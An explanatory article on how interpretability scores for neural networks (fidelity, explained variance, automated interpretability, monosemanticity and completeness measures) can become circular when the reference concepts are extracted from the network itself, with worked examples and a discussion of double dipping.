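# Validating interpretability metrics when the reference concepts come from the model itself

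## What it means to score a network against its own concepts

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A trained network consists of millions or billions of numbers that no person wrote by hand, so researchers build tools that describe what some of those numbers do in terms a person can follow, such as "this part responds to French text". These descriptions can be wrong. An interpretability metric is a score meant to show how good such a description is, or how well a network can be described in this way.

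Many of these scores measure how well a network, or an explanation of it, matches a set of reference concepts. In much current work, a second procedure extracts those concepts from the same network, which makes them a self-derived reference. A high score against such a reference may mean that the explanation is right, or only that the extraction agrees with itself.

### Activations, features and superposition

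A network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the layer's activation for that input. An activation of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a flat sheet, and an activation of 2,000 numbers can likewise be treated as an arrow in a space of 2,000 dimensions. A direction is where an arrow points, regardless of its length.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts. "A dog" and "the colour red" qualify, and so may things for which people have no word. A feature is the network's own representation of a concept. Most work assumes that a feature is a direction, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues,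 2022) states the assumption in this form.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network represents "in French" by the direction (1, 0) and "about food" by the direction (0.6, 0.8). A restaurant review in French, with strength 2 for French and strength 1 for food, then has the activation

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

This activation measures 2.6 along the French direction, although the true strength of French is 2. The extra 0.6 comes from food, because the two directions overlap. This effect is called interference. Anyone who knows both directions can correct for it and recover the strengths exactly, but a researcher studying a real network starts with the activation (2.6, 0.8) and doesn't know either direction.

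Two features in a two-dimensional layer can be stored at right angles, so that they don't interfere. When a layer has more features than dimensions, some must overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network on five features, with only two dimensions to store them in. When most features were present on most inputs, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

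A network can represent more features than it has dimensions with few errors if each feature is rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three features whose directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers the values of all three features exactly. If all three are present equally, their contributions cancel, and the activation is the same as for an input with none of them. No method of reading the activation can tell these two cases apart, but this collision seldom happens when features are rare.

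Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but that can also happen when features do not outnumber neurons. Whatever the cause, individual neurons match concepts poorly, so researchers use procedures that extract a list of concepts instead.

### Three ways of extracting concepts

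A surrogate tree is a decision tree fitted to imitate a network's outputs. To build one for a network that approves or refuses loans, a researcher runs the network on several thousand applications and fits a tree to its decisions, ignoring which borrowers later repaid. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an applicant's income is below 30,000 and, if so, whether they have missed more than two payments. At each branch, the fitting procedure picks the test that best separates the network's approvals from its refusals. These tests, and the groups of applicants they define, become the reference concepts. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the tree and the network give the same output. This basic procedure uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so the network may not contain anything that corresponds to "income below 30,000".

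Clustering finds concepts in the network's own activations. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, collects the activations at one layer, and sorts them into groups of near neighbours. In a common method, the researcher chooses the number of groups and starts with one centre point for each. The algorithm assigns every activation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each group then counts as a concept, and a person or a language model names it by looking for what its members share. In the simplest version, each activation belongs to exactly one group, so a restaurant review written in French must go with the French texts, with the food texts, or into a group of its own.

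A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, drops that restriction. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a latent, with a direction of its own and a set of inputs on which it fires. The SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every latent, z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results (plus a constant), which gives the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity small:

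‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the latents' strengths, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher sets. It encourages sparsity by pushing most strengths to zero. Training could lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the few largest strengths for each input.

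For *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and they report that 20 to 200 latents are typically active at once. Training doesn't attach a meaning to any latent, so a person or a language model afterwards reads passages on which the latent fires and writes a description.

### Why the reference comes from the network

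Nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Karvonen and colleagues say this lack of ground truth is why researchers train SAEs on stand-in goals such as sparsity and accurate reconstruction. Ground truth here means features, circuits or rules that are known because someone put them in the network. In a toy network, the experimenter chooses the features and can check results against them. With a model trained on ordinary text, researchers have to estimate the features, and they then tend to use the estimate as the reference too.

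The obvious alternative is to take the reference concepts from people. A researcher labels a set of texts by some attribute, say positive or negative sentiment, and trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. But Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes find only what someone already thought to look for and could define well enough to label. In one example from their review, a small network trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) solved it with a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, and a list of labels drawn up beforehand would probably not have included it.

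When the goal is to discover concepts nobody expected, it makes sense to derive the reference from the model, because a fixed list of human labels would leave those concepts out. But the reference then depends on how someone extracted it. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text mostly lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have one. A researcher who had only the first kind of SAE could conclude that the model has no such concept.

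The word "feature" has no settled definition either. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as any property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

### Understandable, present, used

A single score can easily conflate three properties of an extracted concept: whether a person can understand it, whether it is present in the network, and whether the network uses it.

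Understanding is the easiest to get and to overrate, because people are good at finding a theme in a handful of examples. Sharkey and colleagues note that interpreting a direction from the inputs with the highest activation often yields a plausible explanation, even when the direction was chosen arbitrarily. They also describe a study of the language model BERT in which annotators found very different meanings for the same direction depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

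Presence means that the activations carry the information. The usual test is a probe, and a low score can mislead as badly as a high one. Shi and colleagues give the smallest possible example, in which a single number carries two yes-or-no features. The number is +1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when both or neither are. If each feature occurs independently on 1 per cent of inputs, reading the sign goes wrong only when both occur, once in 10,000 inputs, and recovers about 99 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear reading recovers 50 per cent, however rare the features are, so a researcher using a linear probe would conclude that each feature is only half present. Even when a feature can be read perfectly, this does not show which direction the network uses to carry it, and Shi and colleagues count identifying that direction as a separate claim.

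A network can carry information without using it to produce its output. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take this distinction from neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can read the category of an object a person sees from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those areas predict how the person will categorise it. Language models similarly encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. To show that a network uses information, a researcher has to intervene by changing the internal quantity that carries it and observing what happens to the output.

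*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives an example in which the answers can differ. A latent may predict the sentiment of a text, and adding its direction may make the model write more cheerfully, but neither result establishes that the model relies on that latent when it judges sentiment.

Each of the common scores measures only part of this. The automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict where a latent fires from a written description of it. That is relevant to understanding, but the latent belongs to the SAE, and the score would be the same even if no later layer of the network responded to the latent's direction. Fidelity has a different limitation, because a decision tree can match every output of a network even if none of the tree's tests corresponds to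 anything inside the network.

### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy is reliable, because its measurements repeat, but not valid, because it doesn't give the true weight. Putting a known weight on the scale would reveal the error. Psychologists have no equivalent check for intelligence or anxiety. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), Cronbach and Meehl introduced construct validity in 1955 for attributes like these, which have no single criterion to check against. The tester instead asks whether a whole pattern of evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the attribute. Researchers who study the features of a language model are in much the same position.

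In that literature, the psychologist Samuel Messick described two threats to validity that also apply here. The first is that a test may leave out part of what it should measure, just as a score averaged over an SAE's latents leaves out whatever the SAE failed to capture. The second is that a test's score may depend on something irrelevant. A latent that fires on one particular word is easy to describe, so a dictionary full of such latents could get a high automated interpretability score while revealing little about how the network computes.

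Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their latents, according to Barez and colleagues. This counts against treating any single dictionary as the list of the network's concepts. Even full agreement would not show that the latents are correct, since two runs of the same procedure can share the same mistake. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise say that recurrence across dictionaries does not validate a latent's meaning. Agreement between different methods is better evidence, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explicitly distinguishes whether methods converge from whether any of them has found the true factors.

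A valid score should at least change when the thing it measures changes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) turns this requirement into two simple checks on the metrics researchers use to grade descriptions of neurons. Many common metrics failed because their scores stayed the same after massive changes to the concept labels, and a metric with this flaw can still be perfectly repeatable.

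### A dictionary praised for rebuilding

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few latents. When researchers propose a new kind of SAE, their main evidence is typically that it reconstructs activations more accurately from equally few latents, so they are mostly evaluating it on the same goal it was trained for.

A bad score on this kind of test is informative. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, its language-modelling performance dropped to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so the dictionary had clearly missed a good deal of what the activations contained. Karvonen and colleagues treat good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. Their extreme case is a dictionary of unlimited size that uses one latent per input. It could reconstruct every activation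 perfectly but explain nothing, because each "concept" would only identify a single input.

The problem also arises in less extreme cases. Suppose that all French restaurant reviews have the same French and food strengths as the earlier review with activation (2.6, 0.8). A correct dictionary has two latents, French and food, and reconstructs the review with strengths 2 and 1, for a sparsity penalty of 3. If we add a third latent, "French writing about food", that points in the direction of (2.6, 0.8), the dictionary can reconstruct the review perfectly with that latent alone, for a penalty of about 2.72. It does as well as before on every other text. The dictionary with three latents therefore gets a better score, even though the network has no third feature.

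## How the scores are computed from trees, clusters and sparse dictionaries

Scores for surrogate trees and clusters use an answer key that comes from the network itself, as the dictionary's score does in the restaurant example. The scores differ in the step at which the key comes from the network and in how much information from other sources the calculation uses.

### Trees fitted to a network's predictions

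One of the earliest methods for fitting a tree to a network is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1995) presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Each split divides the inputs between two branches, so after a few splits a branch may have too few inputs left for choosing the next test reliably. TREPAN then draws artificial inputs and labels them by running the network, which produces an output for any input. This would be impossible with real outcomes, since nobody knows whether an invented borrower would have repaid a loan. The labels in a surrogate tree are therefore self-derived, while the variables it tests, such as income, come from the people who compiled the data.

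Researchers measure fidelity on inputs they did not use to fit the tree. Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) did this in *Concept Tree*. Their original model, a random forest of 200 decision trees that vote, used 134 monthly indicators of the US economy to predict whether unemployment had fallen since the previous month. The calculation is the same for a neural network. Surrogate trees with at most ten nodes had fidelities between 65 and 76 per cent. With only two possible outputs, a coin toss would agree with the forest half the time, so these figures are less impressive than they look.

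Fidelity also differs from accuracy, which compares the tree's predictions with what actually happened. Copying the forest's mistakes raises a tree's fidelity but lowers its accuracy. In this experiment the forest was right 82 per cent of the time, and the surrogates were right between 63 and 75 per cent of the time.

Renard and colleagues warn that a surrogate may choose arbitrarily among the many economic indicators that carry nearly the same information. One tree might test unemployment among men and another unemployment among women, with the same fidelity. Renard and colleagues therefore group related variables, using either an expert's categories or correlations of at least 0.9, and restrict each node to a single group. This makes the tree easier to read, but the labels still come from the model.

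A tree can have high fidelity and still be too large to follow. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) therefore measured average path length, the average number of tests an input goes through before the tree gives an answer. To compute it, they ran the network on a reference set of inputs, turned its outputs into yes-or-no answers, fitted and pruned a tree, and averaged the number of tests across the inputs.

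Take the network that approves or refuses loans. Suppose the fitted tree first tests whether an applicant's income is below 30,000. Half the applicants earn more, and the tree approves them straight away. The other half go on to a second test, whether they have missed more than two payments, and then get their answer. The average path length is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.

If 90 per cent of the applicants earned more than 30,000, the same tree would have an average path length of 1.1. The figure depends on the reference inputs as well as on the network. Wu and colleagues preferred average path length to node count because it matches the work a person does on a typical case. A tree that decides most cases quickly but needs many extra nodes for a few unusual ones would score badly on node count.

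A short average path isn't very informative unless fidelity is also high, since heavy pruning shortens the paths of any tree. Even a useless network can have short paths, and one that approves everybody has a path length of zero. A simple network can also have long paths, because the trees test one variable at a time. If a network approves a loan whenever income exceeds debt, the tree needs a long series of splits to approximate a rule that a person can state in one line.

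Wu and colleagues then trained networks to have short paths, a technique they called tree regularisation. They added the average path length, multiplied by a number λ, to the prediction error that training minimises. Training makes small changes to a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) in whichever direction lowers the error. Fitting a tree gives no such direction, because a small change in the weights either leaves the tree unchanged or alters it abruptly. So they trained a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights, and updated it as those weights changed.

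A demonstration of tree regularisation used 500 points in a square, labelled by whether they lay above a parabola, with some labels near the boundary deliberately flipped. Two standard penalties on weight size did not give both short paths and good predictions at any strength. Tree regularisation gave both, and produced decision boundaries made of horizontal and vertical segments. Only the tree-regularised networks had been trained for short paths, so their advantage on that measure is unsurprising, but it is informative that they kept their predictive performance.

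*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) extends this work to problems where no single small tree is accurate enough. The method penalises the path length separately in regions that experts define beforehand, such as surgical and non-surgical patients in intensive care. The paper also explains that small trees often match ordinary networks poorly because nothing in ordinary training encourages a network to behave like a small tree. After tree regularisation, a short path reflects a real change in the network, whose outputs now follow a simpler rule, but it doesn't show how interpretable the network would have been without that training.

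### Clusters and their coherence

Researchers can extract visual concepts by clustering pieces of images. The best-known procedure is ACE, which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. They applied it to Inception-V3, an image classifier, using 50 images from each class. They cut each image into segments at three levels of detail (15, 50 and 80 segments), to get pieces ranging from patches of texture to whole objects. They enlarged every segment to the network's input size, ran the network on it, and recorded the activation at one of the later layers. The k-means algorithm then grouped segments with similar activations, and ACE discarded the segments furthest from their group's centre. For police vans, the resulting concepts included tyres and the police logo.

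The network is first used in the clustering step, where its activations determine which segments count as similar. If the clusters were scored by how close together their members' activations are, a good score would mostly show that the clustering algorithm had worked, because k-means reduces those distances and discarding outliers reduces them further.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested coherence with people instead. They asked about 30 participants to find the odd one out among six images, five from one concept and one from elsewhere. Participants answered 99 per cent of the questions correctly for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent for concepts that people had labelled by hand. In a second test, participants saw four segments of one concept next to four random segments from the same class, and picked the concept as the more meaningful set 95.6 per cent of the time. They agreed less on how to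 name the concepts. On average, 56 per cent of them described a concept with the most common word or a synonym.

These tests use outside information, and they show that segments with similar activations in the network also look alike to people, which makes the clusters understandable. They don't show that the network treats each cluster as a unit, because a different number of clusters might have divided the same segments into groups that look just as coherent.

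### Completeness

Coherence concerns one concept at a time. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to know whether a whole set of concepts is enough to account for a network's predictions. They split the network f at some layer. The first part turns an input x into an activation, and the second part, h, turns the activation into a prediction. For each concept direction they measure how far the activation points that way and set small values to zero. The resulting list of concept scores, v(x), is all that remains of the input. A small helper network g then tries to turn the list back into an activation that h can use. The completeness of the concepts c₁, …, cₘ is

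η(c₁, …, cₘ) = (max over g of P[y = argmax h(g(v(x)))] − a) / (P[y = argmax f(x)] − a).

Here y is the true label, argmax picks the class with the highest predicted probability, and a is the accuracy of random guessing. The numerator is how far above chance accuracy can reach using the concept scores alone, and the denominator is how far above chance the full network's accuracy is. With ten equally common classes, guessing is right 10 per cent of the time. If the full network is right 90 per cent of the time, and predictions from the concept scores alone are right 74 per cent of the time, then η = (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.8.

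h comes from the network, and the concept directions usually do too, but the labels y come from outside, so completeness is less circular than fidelity. Yeh and colleagues deliberately kept h in the formula so that the score would depend on the network under study, not only on whether some classifier could predict the label from the concepts.

Completeness is a property of a whole set of concepts, and there is no simple way to divide it among them. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose output depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, then knowing all but one of them gives no information about the output, and completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1.

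The accuracy term is easier to grasp for a single yes-or-no concept c and a network with two outputs, coded +1 and −1. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that it then reduces to

S = ½ + ½ × (|E[h | c present]| × P(c present) + |E[h | c absent]| × P(c absent)),

where E[h | c present] is the network's average output on inputs that have the concept. Suppose 40 per cent of the images show wings, and the network's output is "bird" for 90 per cent of those and for 20 per cent of the rest. The average outputs are 0.8 and −0.6, so S = ½ + ½ × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.84. A decision tree with one split, on wings, would match the network's output on 84 per cent of images. In this simplest case the accuracy term is the same number as the fidelity of a one-split tree.

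Yeh and colleagues also used completeness to find concepts. They trained the concept directions and the helper network together to maximise the probability of the correct label given the concept scores. Extra terms in the training objective rewarded directions that were close to their nearest image patches and far from one another. The completeness score of concepts found this way largely measures how well the optimisation worked, much as reconstruction does for an SAE.

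Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that concepts can have high completeness and still make no sense to people. They suggest that the network may then be relying on concepts that are hard to explain. But the optimisation may also have found directions that the network doesn't use, even though they carry enough information to recover the class. The score is high in both cases.

Superfluous concepts don't lower the score either, because g can ignore them. An experiment in *GCI* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2023) happens to show this. It used 1,000 artificial graphs (networks of points and lines) whose class depended only on whether they were red or blue. Some graphs also had a purple point or an attached square, both irrelevant to the class. A set of four concepts, covering both colours and both irrelevant attributes, had a completeness of 99 per cent. *GCI* defines completeness as the plain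 accuracy of a classifier that receives only the concepts, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those from the formula above.

The formula does not require the concepts to come from the network. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark built on restaurant reviews, applied it to four concepts that people had named: food, service, ambiance and noise. Completeness was above 0.9 for every language model in the comparison. The models still supplied the activations, but people had chosen the concepts in advance, so a low score was possible in a way that it is not for optimised concepts.

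At the other extreme, the network can supply everything but the images. In *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, Mutahar and Miller (2022) started with a network that recognises 200 bird species. They broke its last-layer activations into a small number of directions, such as one that seemed to correspond to a yellow body, and fitted a decision tree that tests how strongly each direction is present. In one version, the tree's labels were the species the network predicted. Both the tests and the labels then come from the network, whereas an ordinary surrogate tree tests variables that people chose. They also describe a version fitted to the true species, which can classify birds without the network's final predictions.

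### Explained variance

Explained variance, also written R², puts the reconstruction error from an SAE's training loss, ‖x − x̂‖², on a more convenient scale:

R² = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²).

The sums run over all the test inputs, and x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the remaining error is a fifth of the original variation, R² is 0.8. Some researchers report the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained, and *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) lists that fraction as its training objective. Computing the score on new inputs shows whether the SAE has memorised its training data, but the score still measures how closely the SAE's output matches the network's own activations.

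Explained variance (R²) also depends on how many latents may fire at once. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trained SAEs on activations from CLIP, a model of images and text. R² was around 0.7 with ten active latents and about 0.9 with 64. Comparing SAEs by R² is therefore fair only when they have similar numbers of active latents. Even then, R² mostly reflects whatever varies most. A feature that appears on one input in 10,000 adds almost nothing to the total variation, so an SAE can lose it entirely with little effect on R².

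### Describing a latent and predicting where it fires

The automated interpretability score comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI applied it to single neurons. They showed GPT-4 passages on which a GPT-2 neuron had fired, and how strongly it fired, and had GPT-4 write a short explanation. They then scored the explanation by simulation, in which GPT-4 uses it to estimate how strongly the neuron would respond to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the neuron's real activations.

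In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) adapted the procedure to SAEs with very many latents. They recorded where each latent fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, then gave a language model 40 short passages with those tokens marked. One latent fired on phrases such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the model described it as responding to words for directional movement or change, often a return. In a second prompt, they gave a language model this description and new passages, and asked it to predict where the latent would fire.

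Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less. In detection, the scoring model uses a description of a latent to predict whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones on which the latent fires. A description that gives the right words but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. People also rated 81 descriptions against passages of text. Their ratings correlated moderately with the automated scores, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

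A blog post by the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every case but also matches many passages where the latent is inactive. The description "stop after don't" rarely matches passages where the latent is inactive, but it misses every "won't". Simulation tends to penalize overly broad descriptions too little, because researchers usually apply it to passages chosen for strong activations.

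Including passages that do not activate the latent corrects this, but the proportions matter. Paulo and colleagues put the share of passages that activate a given latent at less than 0.01 per cent. On ordinary text, a scorer that always predicted "inactive" would therefore be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time, which is why *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* warns against plain accuracy. The usual remedy is a balanced test, for example 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that do not.

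Balanced tests can make a description look far more precise than it is. Suppose a description correctly classifies 90 per cent of the passages on which a latent fires and 90 per cent of those on which it is silent, and so scores 90 per cent on the balanced test. In 10,000 ordinary passages, the latent fires about once, but the description wrongly matches about 1,000 passages, so fewer than one in a thousand of the passages that fit the description would activate the latent.

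The choice of examples can also make the test circular. Descriptions written from a latent's strongest activations tend to be concise and specific, but Paulo and colleagues found that they often failed on weaker activations. Scoring the descriptions only on the strongest activations would hide this failure, so Paulo's team drew ten test passages from each tenth of the range of activation strengths.

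In all these tests, the correct answers are the latent's own firings. The scoring model supplies outside knowledge of what words such as "retreat" mean. The score is therefore a reasonable test of the description, though not of the latent's role in the network.

### Scores without descriptions

A latent may also get a low automated interpretability score because a model described it poorly. Paulo and Belrose (2025) removed the description step in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. Their test resembles the human test of ACE. A person or language model sees five short passages, four on which the latent fires and one on which it doesn't, and has to find the intruder. Random guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves for 56 latents from SAEs trained on a small language model, and were right 65 per cent of the time on average. About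 a third of the latents scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

In a variant of the test, the latent fired on all five passages, but with a different strength on one of them. If a latent represented a single yes-or-no concept, its strength should not matter, and a language model should find the odd passage only about 20 per cent of the time, by chance. But the model found a weak example among four strong ones 51 per cent of the time. Strong and weak activations therefore differ somewhat in meaning for many of these latents, and a score based only on the strongest examples would not reveal this.

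Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the language model with a much smaller embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The test measures whether a passage that activates the latent is closer to other such passages than to passages that don't. The test is fast, but its results correlated with the human scores at only 0.48, against 0.84 for the language model. An embedding model captures the overall content of a passage but largely misses which word activated the latent.

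Researchers also use embedding models to score latents in image models. A latent is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. The usual monosemanticity score, which *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adopts, measures the similarity among the images that activate a latent. The choice of embedding model can change this score a great deal. Filus and Pokuciński found that the average similarity between two images was 0.52 in CLIP's embeddings and 0.07 in those of DINOv3, a model trained on images alone. A latent that fired on random images would therefore score about 0.5 with CLIP and close to zero with DINOv3. If the embedding model is also the network that the SAE explains, as it was in most of their comparisons, the score is self-derived as well.

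The Tversky monosemanticity score, named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, needs neither labels nor an embedding model. It describes each image by the set of latents that fire on it, counting a latent only if its strength exceeds its average on the training data. The similarity of two images is the number of latents they share, divided by the number that fire on at least one of them. If latents for wings, beaks and feathers fire on one image, and latents for wings, beaks and water fire on another, the images share two of four latents, so their similarity is 0.5. A latent's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 pairs of images that activate it.

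The reasoning is that a latent for birds' wings should fire on images that also activate latents for beaks and feathers, while a latent that mixes unrelated concepts should fire on images with little else in common. But the other latents come from the same SAE, so the score compares the dictionary with itself. Suppose ten near-identical latents always fire together on a set of unrelated images, and each image also activates one latent that the others don't. Any two of these images activate twelve latents between them and share ten, so all ten copies score 0.83. Filus and Pokuciński recognise the problem and suggest checking how widely the images vary in the original network's activations. This would catch many such cases, but it still relies on the network's own measure of similarity.

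Their strongest evidence comes from labelled images. They trained a simple classifier to recognise 100 kinds of object from an SAE's latents, zeroed the latents with the largest weights for a class, and measured how much accuracy fell for that class. They did this for 18 SAEs on each of three image models. When they removed one latent, the fall correlated with the SAE's average Tversky score at between 0.72 and 0.84. However, SAEs that allowed fewer active latents tended to have both higher scores and larger falls, so sparsity alone could account for much of the correlation. *Beyond the Hard Budget* uses labels more directly, through class purity, which measures how far a single class dominates among the images that activate a latent.

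### Counting effective features

The last of these scores concerns the network more than the SAE. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how much superposition a layer contains, and in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* they defined an effective number of features. They add up each latent's strength over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives latent i a share pᵢ. The effective-feature count is

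F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The sum in the exponent is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 97 per cent of the total and three others have 1 per cent each, F is about 1.2. The effective count F always lies between 1 and the number of latents in the dictionary. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives the measure of superposition. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons. In one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents fired at least sometimes, but the effective count was 5,600.

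F measures how evenly activation is spread over the SAE's latents. Bereska and colleagues interpret it as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but that can't be exactly right, because four features at right angles need four neurons even if three of them rarely occur. F also depends on the SAE. If one of four equal latents splits into two that each take half its activation, F rises from 4 to about 4.8, even though the network hasn't changed. When the sparsity penalty was weak, F kept growing as Bereska and colleagues enlarged the dictionary. F tracks superposition well in toy networks with known features, but they advise using it mainly to compare networks analysed with identical SAE settings.

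| Score | Source of the reference | Outside information used | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The network's outputs | Choice of variables and test inputs | The tree and the network usually give the same output |
| Average path length | A tree fitted to the network's outputs | Choice of variables and reference inputs | A typical input goes through many tests, so low values are better |
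| Coherence of clusters, tested with people | Clusters of the network's activations | Human judgement | People can spot an image that doesn't belong to the cluster |
| Completeness | Directions in the network's activations, unless people name the concepts | True class labels | The concept scores are enough to recover most of the network's accuracy |
| Explained variance | The network's activations | None | Reconstructions are close to the activations |
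| Automated interpretability score | The latent's own firings | A language model's knowledge | A written description predicts where the latent fires |
| Intruder detection | The latent's own firings | Judgement of a person or language model | Passages that activate the latent have something recognisable in common |
| Embedding-based monosemanticity | Images that activate the latent | An embedding model, if it is not the network itself | These images have similar embeddings |
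| Tversky monosemanticity score | The SAE's other latents | None | Images that activate the latent also activate many of the same other latents |
| Effective-feature count | Each latent's share of total activation | None | Activation is spread evenly over many latents |

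## Theory: when a score cannot tell a right concept from a wrong one

A score is evidence for a concept only if a wrong concept would probably have scored lower. Fidelity, explained variance and measures of clustering can all fail this requirement, for three reasons. Selection circularity occurs when researchers use the same data to choose a concept and to test it. Objective circularity occurs when the score measures what the extraction procedure was built to maximise. Non-uniqueness occurs when many sets of concepts get the same score. Testing on new data removes selection circularity, but not the other two problems.

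### Choosing and testing on the same data

Neuroscientists call selection circularity "double dipping". In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) showed how badly it can distort results. They used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate in one task, and whether it was pleasant in the other. They selected the voxels (small cubes of the scanned volume) in one brain region that responded differently to any two conditions, then trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified the task more than 90 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, but it did just as well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

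The researchers split the scans into training and test sets too late, after they had used all of them to choose voxels. When they chose voxels from separate data, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance on both the random numbers and the real task. It still recognised the object's category about 75 per cent of the time, so that effect was real but exaggerated. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis with this fault in 42 per cent of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008.

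The same thing can happen with a sparse dictionary. Suppose a researcher wants a latent for sarcasm and has 100 labelled texts, half of them sarcastic. None of the dictionary's 16,000 latents is related to sarcasm, and each fires on a random half of the texts. A typical latent will match the labels on about 50 texts, but the best of the 16,000 will match on about 70. On 100 new texts, that latent will match on only about 50. Sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to classify texts by a labelled attribute, also involves choosing latents by how well they match the labels, so it needs separate texts for choosing the latents and for testing them.

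Clusters are an exception, because new data do not always reveal that a division is false. If activations vary along a single line and follow a normal distribution centred on zero, an algorithm that looks for two clusters will split them near zero. The averages of the two halves will then be about 0.8 standard deviations above and below zero. New activations split at the same point will show the same difference, although there is only one cluster.

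Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated data with no groups, clustered the points, and applied a standard test for a difference between the clusters' averages. The test gave false positives far too often, even when they formed the clusters on one part of the data and ran the test on another. Their correction compares the observed difference only with differences in data that would have produced the same clusters. In one of their examples, the averages of two clusters are 4 units apart, and the algorithm would have found these clusters at any distance above 2.8. The corrected test therefore measures how unusual 4 is only among distances above 2.8.

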